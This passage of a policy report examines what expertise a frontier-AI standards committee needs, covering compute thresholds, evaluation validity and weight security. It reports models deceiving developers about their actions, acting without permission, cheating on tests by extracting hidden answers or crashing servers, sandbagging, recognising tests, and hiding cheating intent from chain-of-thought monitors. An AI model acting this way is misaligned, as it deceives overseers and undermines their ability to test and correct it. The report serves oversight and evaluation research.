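During a training run, engineers have to keep the cluster working. In 2024, Meta reported that it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 processors. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so they can restart from the last good one. They learn mostly from experience how to tell a failing chip from a bad batch of data.

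Reinforcement learning also requires designing tasks and graders. Models often find a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted, which is known as reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends reviewing the training tasks, both by hand and with AI agents, and adjusting graders to penalise reward hacking. A builder who has watched many training runs may recognise a suspicious jump in the score sooner than someone who knows only the theory.

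Some faults don't appear in the score at all. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published an account of training SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters. Because the team had kept records from training their previous, smaller model, they noticed after a trillion tokens that SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than the smaller model had at the same point. They traced the problem to a mistake in how the software set the model's starting values across several processors, and restarted the training.

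| Part of the work | What anyone can read | What people learn mainly by doing it | What companies usually keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The form of scaling laws | When a small run is a bad guide to a large one | The fitted constants |
| Data | Filtering methods and some complete datasets | Which data will cause trouble later | Sources and proportions |
| Cluster | Failure counts and restart methods | How to trace a slowdown to its cause | Detailed layout and software |
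| Reinforcement learning | The basic algorithms | How to tell real skill from reward hacking | Tasks, graders and the amount of compute |
| Spotting faults | Common warning signs | Which oddities deserve a halt | Most records of past failures |

A disclosure rule would give the committee only the information in the last column. For the experience in the second-to-last column, the committee needs people who have it, as members or witnesses.

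### Counting the compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning danger across a whole society or market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its parameter count or dataset size, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains.

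Engineers estimate pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

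which is 37 per cent below the threshold. Apertus, a model that Swiss universities released in 2025, is about this size.

The formula covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them at about six. The amount of this training is rarely public, but Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* contains a guess that one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, may have gone through ten trillion tokens of it. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model did the same, and that a larger model had written some of its pretraining text:

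| Part of training | Assumption | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Synthetic data | A model with 400 billion parameters wrote 2 trillion of those tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 trillion tokens, generated and learned from | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 13.5 × 10²⁴, or 1.35 × 10²⁵ |

On these assumptions the model is well over the threshold, and reinforcement learning alone would have taken it there. The total still leaves out the compute used to run the model after training. A model that reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering, instead of 1,000, uses about a hundred times as much compute on the question and may solve harder problems, but its training compute is the same.

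The drafters foresaw part of this. One of the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, counts synthetic data and fine-tuning towards the total, so a company that applied only the formula could undercount. Any engineer who had trained a language model, even at a university, could have warned them about the omissions. The likely size of the reinforcement learning term was much harder to predict. Negotiators agreed the Act in December 2023, nine months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. At the time, perhaps only a few people inside the leading companies could have guessed how large that term would become, and they might not have been free to say so.

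Wide consultation did help later, in 2025, when the European Commission (2025) sought views on how to define a general-purpose model and estimate its training compute. Respondents had no vote on the result. The Commission's working paper had proposed a threshold of 10²² operations for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final figure in the European Commission's *General FAQ* is ten times higher, and the Commission treats it as a guide, not an absolute rule.

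Even so, the counting method can determine which side of the threshold a model falls on. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats two of the Commission's worked examples. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² operations. The other has one billion parameters but took 370,000 processor-hours, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The smaller model would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total by the formula, seven times as many as Apertus used.

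Meta published the same size and processor-hours for its Llama 3.2 1B model, and reported training it on up to 9 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, the formula gives about 5.4 × 10²² operations. The 10²³ threshold lies between this result and the Commission's total. Part of the difference may come from larger models that Meta ran to provide training targets, and part from the assumption, implied by the Commission's total, that the processors ran at about half their top speed throughout. Someone who had trained small models would probably question that assumption, even without having worked at a frontier company.

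A committee could also require the company to explain how it estimated its training compute. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, EU rules require a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks if a model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold or is expected to, and to give both the estimate and the method. An auditor can then compare the estimate with electricity bills and processor logs.

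### When a changed model needs new tests

Developers increasingly update models without retraining them from scratch (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, 2025). If a standard requires tests for every "new model", the committee has to say which updates count as one.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which an OpenAI manager said the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to make future models by applying more reinforcement learning to the same base model (the product of pretraining). If the committee required new tests only after a new pretraining run, those models could go untested.

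The European Commission (2025) uses compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it. The usual threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations in the 70-billion-parameter example. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties that apply to such models. This may be a reasonable way to assign legal responsibility, but it is a poor guide to when a model needs retesting, because removing a model's safety training can take far less compute. In 2023 researchers did this to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than 200 dollars.

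A model can also need new tests when only its use has changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some staff use a model designed to work on tasks for a long time. The staff saw failures that the pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored limited use. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company's governance framework now covers some of these cases. It requires OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and to revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or new integrations increase the risk.

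A government drafter could turn that into a requirement without having trained anything. Builders could help more with how often it would apply. If a company makes small updates every week, it may be unable to run the full set of tests each time, and the committee would need to know whether a short test can reliably show when the long one is necessary. Companies have the relevant before-and-after scores, and an independent evaluator could analyse them. Testing could also start earlier. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported.

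### Hiding the chain of thought from the grader

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A human or automated monitor can read it for signs that the model intends to cheat. But if the grader in reinforcement learning gives low scores to reasoning about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the safety documents the company thinks developers should prepare before continuing frontier training. Among other practices, it recommends that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

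People outside the AI companies were able to work this out and propose it once OpenAI had published the experimental evidence. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model penalised for thinking about cheating learned to hide its intentions. That July, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research led a joint paper, written with staff from the main companies, that urged developers to preserve readable reasoning.

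Companies have found it hard to keep chains of thought out of the scoring process during training. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8 per cent of them in training that affected three of its models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI found similar mistakes only after it built a system to scan its past runs for them. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, a faulty grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts. Both companies employ some of the world's most experienced builders, so having a builder on the committee would not have been enough to prevent such accidents.

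OpenAI then checked whether its mistake had done any harm, and asked Redwood Research, an independent safety organisation, to comment on a draft. The company had two main pieces of evidence. Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that did not, and a measure of how easily a monitor could detect bad behaviour stayed fairly steady during the affected training. After discussions with colleagues and OpenAI staff, the reviewer mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra worry the mistake had caused him.

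Neither measurement could rule out that the grader penalised only the rare attempts in which the model admitted to seeking power. If the model did so in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, that would be about 15 attempts in every million, too few to show up in the average. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) In a large enough run, even those few could teach the model to stay silent about its aims. But OpenAI had left out the size of the run because it was commercially sensitive.

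In this case an outsider understood the argument well enough to find the gap in it, and OpenAI added answers to the review's most important questions before publishing. The reviewer mainly lacked a number that the company had kept private. But experience building models might really be needed to judge how quickly a very weak training pressure adds up to a changed habit. The reviewer assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the amount of training, and adds that frontier reinforcement learning teams probably know much more. Those teams may not know either, since OpenAI's experiments had tested other features of the reasoning.

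To check the practice itself, an auditor needs access to the training code and records. Someone who can read software can see what text a program passes to the grader. In a pilot in July and August 2026, Redwood and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each sent one researcher into OpenAI with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. But The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI could redact the public summary, and that the two groups could not independently disclose what it had removed. A later agreement with Apollo is somewhat better. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes to training. Apollo will also be allowed to explain how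 any redactions affect its conclusions.

The committee could therefore require developers to scan every reinforcement learning run for graders that received the model's reasoning, and to report how many attempts those graders scored. A ban alone would miss unnoticed accidents. The scan would not detect other causes of unreliable reasoning, however. Redwood warns that a model can inherit the problem by training on an earlier model's output, and that rewards for final answers can also change the reasoning that precedes them.

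### What bomb designers could not write down

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in a dangerous technology is MacKenzie and Spinardi's (1995) *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Drawing on the historical record and designers' recollections, they argue that such knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. If design stopped and nobody trained successors, they say, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", and a country that wanted them back would partly have to reinvent them.

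The two sociologists recall in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not taken seriously. A standards committee of theorists could also underestimate practical difficulties. For example, it might require a company to repeat a large training run exactly to verify a record, without realising that thousands of processors working together rarely produce identical results twice.

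Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how a weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, tested in the 1960s whether outsiders could design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. The laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons. They produced a design it considered credible, but they never had to build it. The experiment fits with MacKenzie and Spinardi's finding, since a person can understand a design from published science and still lack the skill to manufacture it. A committee member's job is closer to understanding the design than to manufacturing it. Their study is therefore good evidence that builders have knowledge nobody can get from papers, but weaker evidence that only builders can judge a requirement.

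Companies also benefit if others believe that only people who build AI models can judge them. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, argues that what counts as weapons knowledge, and how much it matters, is always open to debate, and that people's positions in that debate follow their interests. This applies equally to evaluators who say that experience of training models is unnecessary.

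Open training projects are another source of experience. Hugging Face published its account of SmolLM3, and the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo 3 models in 2025. Marin, a project led from Stanford, posts its experiments publicly as they run, including the ones that fail. The engineers on these projects have trained models themselves and can speak freely about it. They could have helped with the compute rule and would know why an exact rerun is unrealistic.

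Their experience doesn't cover everything the committee needs. By the formula, SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the EU threshold. Apertus came much closer to the threshold, but neither project ran reinforcement learning on the scale that Redwood guessed for OpenAI. For clauses about reinforcement learning, the committee still needs evidence from people who have recently worked on it at a leading company.

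### How quickly a builder's knowledge ages

Nobody seems to have measured how long a former employee's knowledge of frontier training stays useful, and it probably depends on the subject. The formula for pretraining compute and the general form of scaling laws have lasted since about 2020, but methods for containing a model during training can change within months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has significantly restructured its research systems since July, so an engineer who left in June would remember a different system. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and isolates them with virtual machines and barriers around the whole cluster.

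With a one-year cooling-off period, someone who left OpenAI in autumn 2025 would join the committee having missed the discovery of the grading accidents and most of the company's new rules for reinforcement learning. Former staff may also have signed confidentiality agreements, which often prevent them from sharing their most recent knowledge.

Weapons designers have had a related problem since nuclear testing ended. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied their laboratories, describes scientists training a new generation to maintain devices they could not test. The newcomers had to make sense of data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets. In AI, by contrast, practice keeps changing after an expert leaves, so a former builder who studies the old records carefully may still get current practice wrong.

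A former builder still has a sense of where things go wrong. Someone who has seen a grader receive the wrong text will ask whether it is happening again, even if the software has changed. To check whether a candidate's knowledge is still good enough, the committee could ask for written comments on a recent incident report. Current engineers from several companies could then mark the comments without knowing who wrote them, much as the physicists marked Collins. The committee could repeat the test every year, and a member who did badly could spend a few weeks with a training team or give up the seat.

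## Evaluation science

Most of what a committee needs to know about testing comes from fields older than AI. Psychologists have long studied whether an exam measures the ability it is meant to measure, and statisticians know how far to trust a result from ten trials. The committee needs the expertise of people who build models less for clauses about testing than for clauses about training, except when a test involves training the model further or when the model can tell a test from real use.

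### What makes a test valid

Every test of a model uses a score to stand for an ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The ability, or *construct*, is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the correct answer. A test has construct validity if a high score is good evidence of the ability. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to judge tests of things they could not check directly, such as personality.

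Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 papers, dating from 2024 or earlier, that introduced tests of language models. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the tests used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate because reviewers who independently read the same papers agreed only moderately.

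Choosing the tasks is a sampling problem. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

A well-made test can also measure the wrong thing for a particular standard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated attacks on company networks, but a low score on these would not show that a developer had met the invented clause about a model that helps a lone attacker break in. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the simulations start after the attacker has got in, and that the networks are small and undefended. The model also works alone, while the clause is about how much it helps a person. A high score would still be a reason to worry. A committee member could work out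 from the test's description why a low score is not enough, without knowing how to train a model.

Official guidance now covers much of this. In January 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published a draft called NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft reflects the centre's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations, so developers probably influenced it indirectly. Outsiders could also comment on the draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, described research into how reliably AI agents perform.

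The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, adapts this advice for outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026). It tells them to define what they are measuring before they start, justify their choice of tasks, check automated graders against human judgement and report uncertainty. A committee could turn most of that into requirements. But the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results, and it defers to other documents on testing safeguards and studying how much a model helps its users. A clause about a lone attacker needs these missing parts most.

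### Ten attempts at one attack

AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In May 2026 it reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per model, the difference could be due to chance.

Statisticians often use the Wilson interval to show the range of true success rates that fits such a result. For an observed rate p in n attempts, it runs between the two values of

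[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 6 successes in 10 attempts, this gives

(0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384,

or about 31 to 83 per cent. For 3 in 10, the interval is about 11 to 60 per cent. Both models could have a true success rate of 45 per cent.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is real, so a statistician would also compare the results directly. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows that two equally able models would differ by at least this much about 37 per cent of the time. If the true rates were 60 and 30 per cent, AISI would need about 42 attempts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. AISI reported the counts without claiming that they showed a difference in ability. It also had other evidence of Mythos Preview's ability, because the model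 was the first to complete AISI's second simulated network.

More attempts would still reveal little about performance on other networks. NIST's *New Report* explains that NIST AI 800-3, another guide from the US centre, separates two kinds of accuracy that a single score can blur. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the test. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider set of questions that the test represents, which is more uncertain. A thousand runs of "The Last Ones" would give a very precise success rate for one imaginary company, but testers need more networks if a standard is about companies in general.

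NIST recommends considering statistical models that estimate both how hard each question is and how capable each AI model is. Other fields use them routinely, but few AI evaluators do. In data from 22 AI models, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard the question writers thought a question was and how hard it was for the models. A clause requiring "expert-level" questions would therefore not guarantee a demanding test.

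### How hard the testers try

For elicitation, the International Network recommends tuning prompts and settings on one part of the questions and reporting results only from the other. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. Testers who tune their prompts on the final questions may get a score that they could not reproduce on new questions. The network calls this mistake, which any statistician would recognise, one of the most common and consequential in elicitation.

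The testers also have to decide how much computation the model may use. For its long-running measure of hacking ability, AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, though it acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the measure. For the simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that a higher limit would improve results.

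Both limits are reasonable for their purpose, but if a standard only requires a test of hacking ability, a developer could choose the lower one. The committee could tie the token budget to the attacker named in the clause. If the clause covers a criminal gang that can afford 100 million tokens, a test with 2.5 million does not show what the gang could do. Committee members need to recognize that the budget matters, though an engineer can tell them what the tokens cost.

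### One model, three scores

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. It gives a model software tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day or so, and then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

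| How METR counted an attempt that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, which is its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a standard required stronger security for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. The requirement would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under the first rule but would apply under either of the others, even if everyone agreed on what the model did.

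The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the committee wants to know. Cheating is a failure if the committee is measuring how much legitimate software work a model can do, but finding a loophole looks more like a success if the concern is what the model might do to a computer system with a weakness its owners have missed. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The suite had few long tasks to begin with, since only five of its 228 take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

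Testers also need a definition of cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define it for CAISI as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. A model can therefore cheat without breaking a written rule, and NIST's *Background* explains that cheating depends on the evaluator's intention, not the model's. Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search CAISI's past test records. In at least 4.8 per cent of the records from one internal hacking test, models had succeeded by cheating. They had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the vulnerability that the test was about. Such a crash is weak evidence of a model's skill with the vulnerability, but in a real attack it would still take down a company's server.

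People who build models can explain why models learn to cheat on tests, since the cheating resembles the reward hacking they see in training, but the committee still has to decide how to count it. The standard has to state the scoring rule before the test, because a developer who chooses the rule afterwards can pick the one that gives the score it wants.

### Who found the faults in well-known tests

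SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, using hidden tests to check their fixes. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier set and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported on an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 per cent of the 138 had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, the audit provides much less evidence about faulty problems that let wrong answers pass.

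OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It first noticed this in its own model's chain of thought, which outsiders normally can't see in full. It then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions. An independent evaluator could have done this questioning with ordinary access to the models.

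OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an outsider's audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, done with help from Claude. Many of the hidden tests barely checked the required function, and one expected the wrong answer, so it would have rejected a correct solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

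In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, working five to a task in a separate review, counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of tasks were broken overall. The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had also adopted the test, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows, so its independence had not protected it from the same mistake.

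The third case is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. An outside reader also found that a formula in the first public sample problem made no sense, and the problem's author confirmed this in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so Epoch was not entirely independent of the companies whose models it tests.

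In all three cases, the people who found the faults needed to understand the subject of the test, whether software or number theory. They could not have learned that a formula was wrong from experience of training a frontier model. OpenAI's main advantages were money, computing power and records of many failed attempts. A committee could give outsiders similar records by requiring developers to hand over full test logs.

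Before the committee uses a test to set a safety limit, it could require subject experts to check a random sample of the tasks, including some that models pass. If a test rejects correct answers, it makes models look weaker than they are and a dangerous one may stay below the limit, while accepting wrong answers may bring a harmless model under the rules. The models should also not have seen the answers. A new NIST testing programme provides "blind" data, similar to the held-out tests in Hassabis's plan, but it begins with image analysis rather than dangerous capabilities (Defense One, 2026).

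### When elicitation requires training

Better prompts do not always bring out what a model can do. The model may refuse because of its safety training, or it may never have been trained to use the tools that the test requires. Someone who stole the weights could remove both obstacles by training the model further. If the standard covers weight theft, the tests need to include some further training.

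Independent evaluators can learn to uncover a model's hidden abilities, because the basic technique is public. In 2024, researchers outside the frontier companies trained small open models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. They then trained the models on a few good examples without the password, which was often enough to restore the full ability.

Using training to elicit a capability is harder with a frontier model. The evaluator needs enough computing power and either the weights or a developer willing to run the training. For complicated skills such as a long network attack, there may be few good examples to copy, so the evaluator would have to use reinforcement learning, which developers learn largely by doing. If the model's score does not rise after a week of training, somebody has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or the training went badly.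 The International Network's advice on elicitation covers prompts and settings but not how to make this decision.

One solution is for the developer to do the training while an outside evaluator chooses the skill and keeps the final questions secret. The developer then couldn't tune the model to the questions, but it could still make a half-hearted attempt, so the committee would need to specify a minimum effort, such as an amount of computing and a number of different training methods. This part of an evaluation standard gives builders their strongest claim to a committee seat, because members who have never run such training might set a minimum that is trivial to meet. The committee could also consult a builder from another company, who would have less reason to keep the minimum low for the developer's sake.

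### Models that recognise a test

If a model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability. It may also do something harmful because it assumes that a simulation has no consequences. In each case, the score is a poor predictor of how the model will behave after release.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered questions about them, such as whether a conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. A model's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.76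 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source companies scored higher than that company's older models.

The researchers came from AISI and LASR Labs, a research programme. Their method needs only the access a paying customer has. Much of their work was ordinary measurement science. Every model rated records produced by Claude models as more like real use. About 11 per cent of the variation in ratings was due to which model had written the record, enough to change the ranking of the models. The researchers reduced this error with a correction similar to one geneticists use for differences between batches of laboratory samples.

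Their result shows what models can notice when asked, but not how often a model considers unprompted that it might be in a test, or acts on that thought. Testers can read the chain of thought for remarks about being in a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Another method is to find the model's internal pattern associated with recognising a test, weaken it, and see whether the model behaves differently. Li and colleagues cite several groups that have done this, some on models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders need the developer's help to do it on closed models.

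A committee could require developers to repeat important tests with the model's internal signal of being tested weakened, and to report any change in the results. Simply requiring them to remove the model's awareness of tests would be a mistake. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models frame being tested in different ways, which affect their behaviour differently, so the total amount of suppression is an unreliable target. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

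Builders could help explain where a model's awareness of being tested comes from. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that one of its models mentioned being in a test about 20 per cent of the time early in training and 80 per cent by the end. Only someone with checkpoints from the whole training run could observe that change. A builder might also know which training tasks resemble the tests closely enough to teach a model to spot them. It is less clear whether anyone knows how to reliably prevent this awareness.

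### What METR and AISI needed from developers

METR and AISI do not train frontier models, but both have produced results that governments and companies take seriously. Their record shows what an outside organisation can achieve, but it is weaker evidence about people who have never worked at a frontier company, because some METR and AISI staff have.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected the cheating, showed how much the scoring rule mattered, and still judged that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. To do this, METR needed substantial help from OpenAI, which supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one with fewer safeguards), access to the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up its coding software. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and told METR about incidents inside the company. Because METR's own measurement was so uncertain, its conclusion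 relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had accepted the same condition when it tested an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says the review was for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A standard could remove that right while still letting a company protect its trade secrets, and a lawyer could draft it without help from builders.

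METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see. If a later model shows much less bad behaviour, its developer may have made it safer, or training may have taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks that outsiders cannot tell which has happened from a normal test before release, even with better access to the finished model, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. They would also have to understand what the training had rewarded, so experience of building models could help them.

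AISI has built its own hacking tests and timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its main set. Only six tasks in that set take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. More money and experts willing to do long tasks could fix that shortage. But AISI depends on developers for access to models. After it had published results for Mythos Preview, it received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both simulated networks. Without that version, AISI's published results would have understated what the model could do. A standard could require developers to tell evaluators about each new version and give them access to it, with enough time to repeat the tests.

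## Security engineering

A standard for frontier models must address two security problems. Outsiders may steal a model or secretly alter it, and a model may escape the environment in which a company is training or testing it. Security engineers have decades of experience with theft and tampering but less with preventing escape, which is known as containment. The nearest established practice is malware analysis, in which an engineer runs a hostile program on an isolated machine to see what it does, but malware does not usually search for new ways out during the analysis.

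### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight theft uses the scale of security levels (SLs) from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. The report defines each level by the attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
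| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

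Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to get at the weights, including hacking, bribery and break-ins, and estimates how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. A committee could use the scale to fill in the "named class of attacker" in the invented clause.

An auditor can't stage a billion-dollar theft attempt to test a company's security, so the committee also has to specify which measures count as SL5. The attacker sizes that define the security levels may become outdated quickly because they assume human attackers. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If a criminal can rent AI that does the work of ten skilled hackers, SL2 may no longer stop someone with $10,000.

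*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most companies at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5, the top level, could take five years of research and development.

The most detailed attempt to define SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of its standard and has 43 requirements. These start with buildings, hardware and staffing because companies must plan those years ahead. The target date is 2028 or 2029. The task force says a small core team leads a technical group of about 100 people, made up of security engineers from frontier companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. The company participants work on security, so they are not necessarily builders.

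A committee that includes model builders takes on a security problem. Knowledge of how to build models can sometimes be passed on in a short conversation, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five-level approach to this knowledge. The explanations that make a builder useful to the committee may also be the ones a foreign intelligence service wants, so the committee would need rules on who attends those discussions and who keeps the notes.

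### Established measures and new ones

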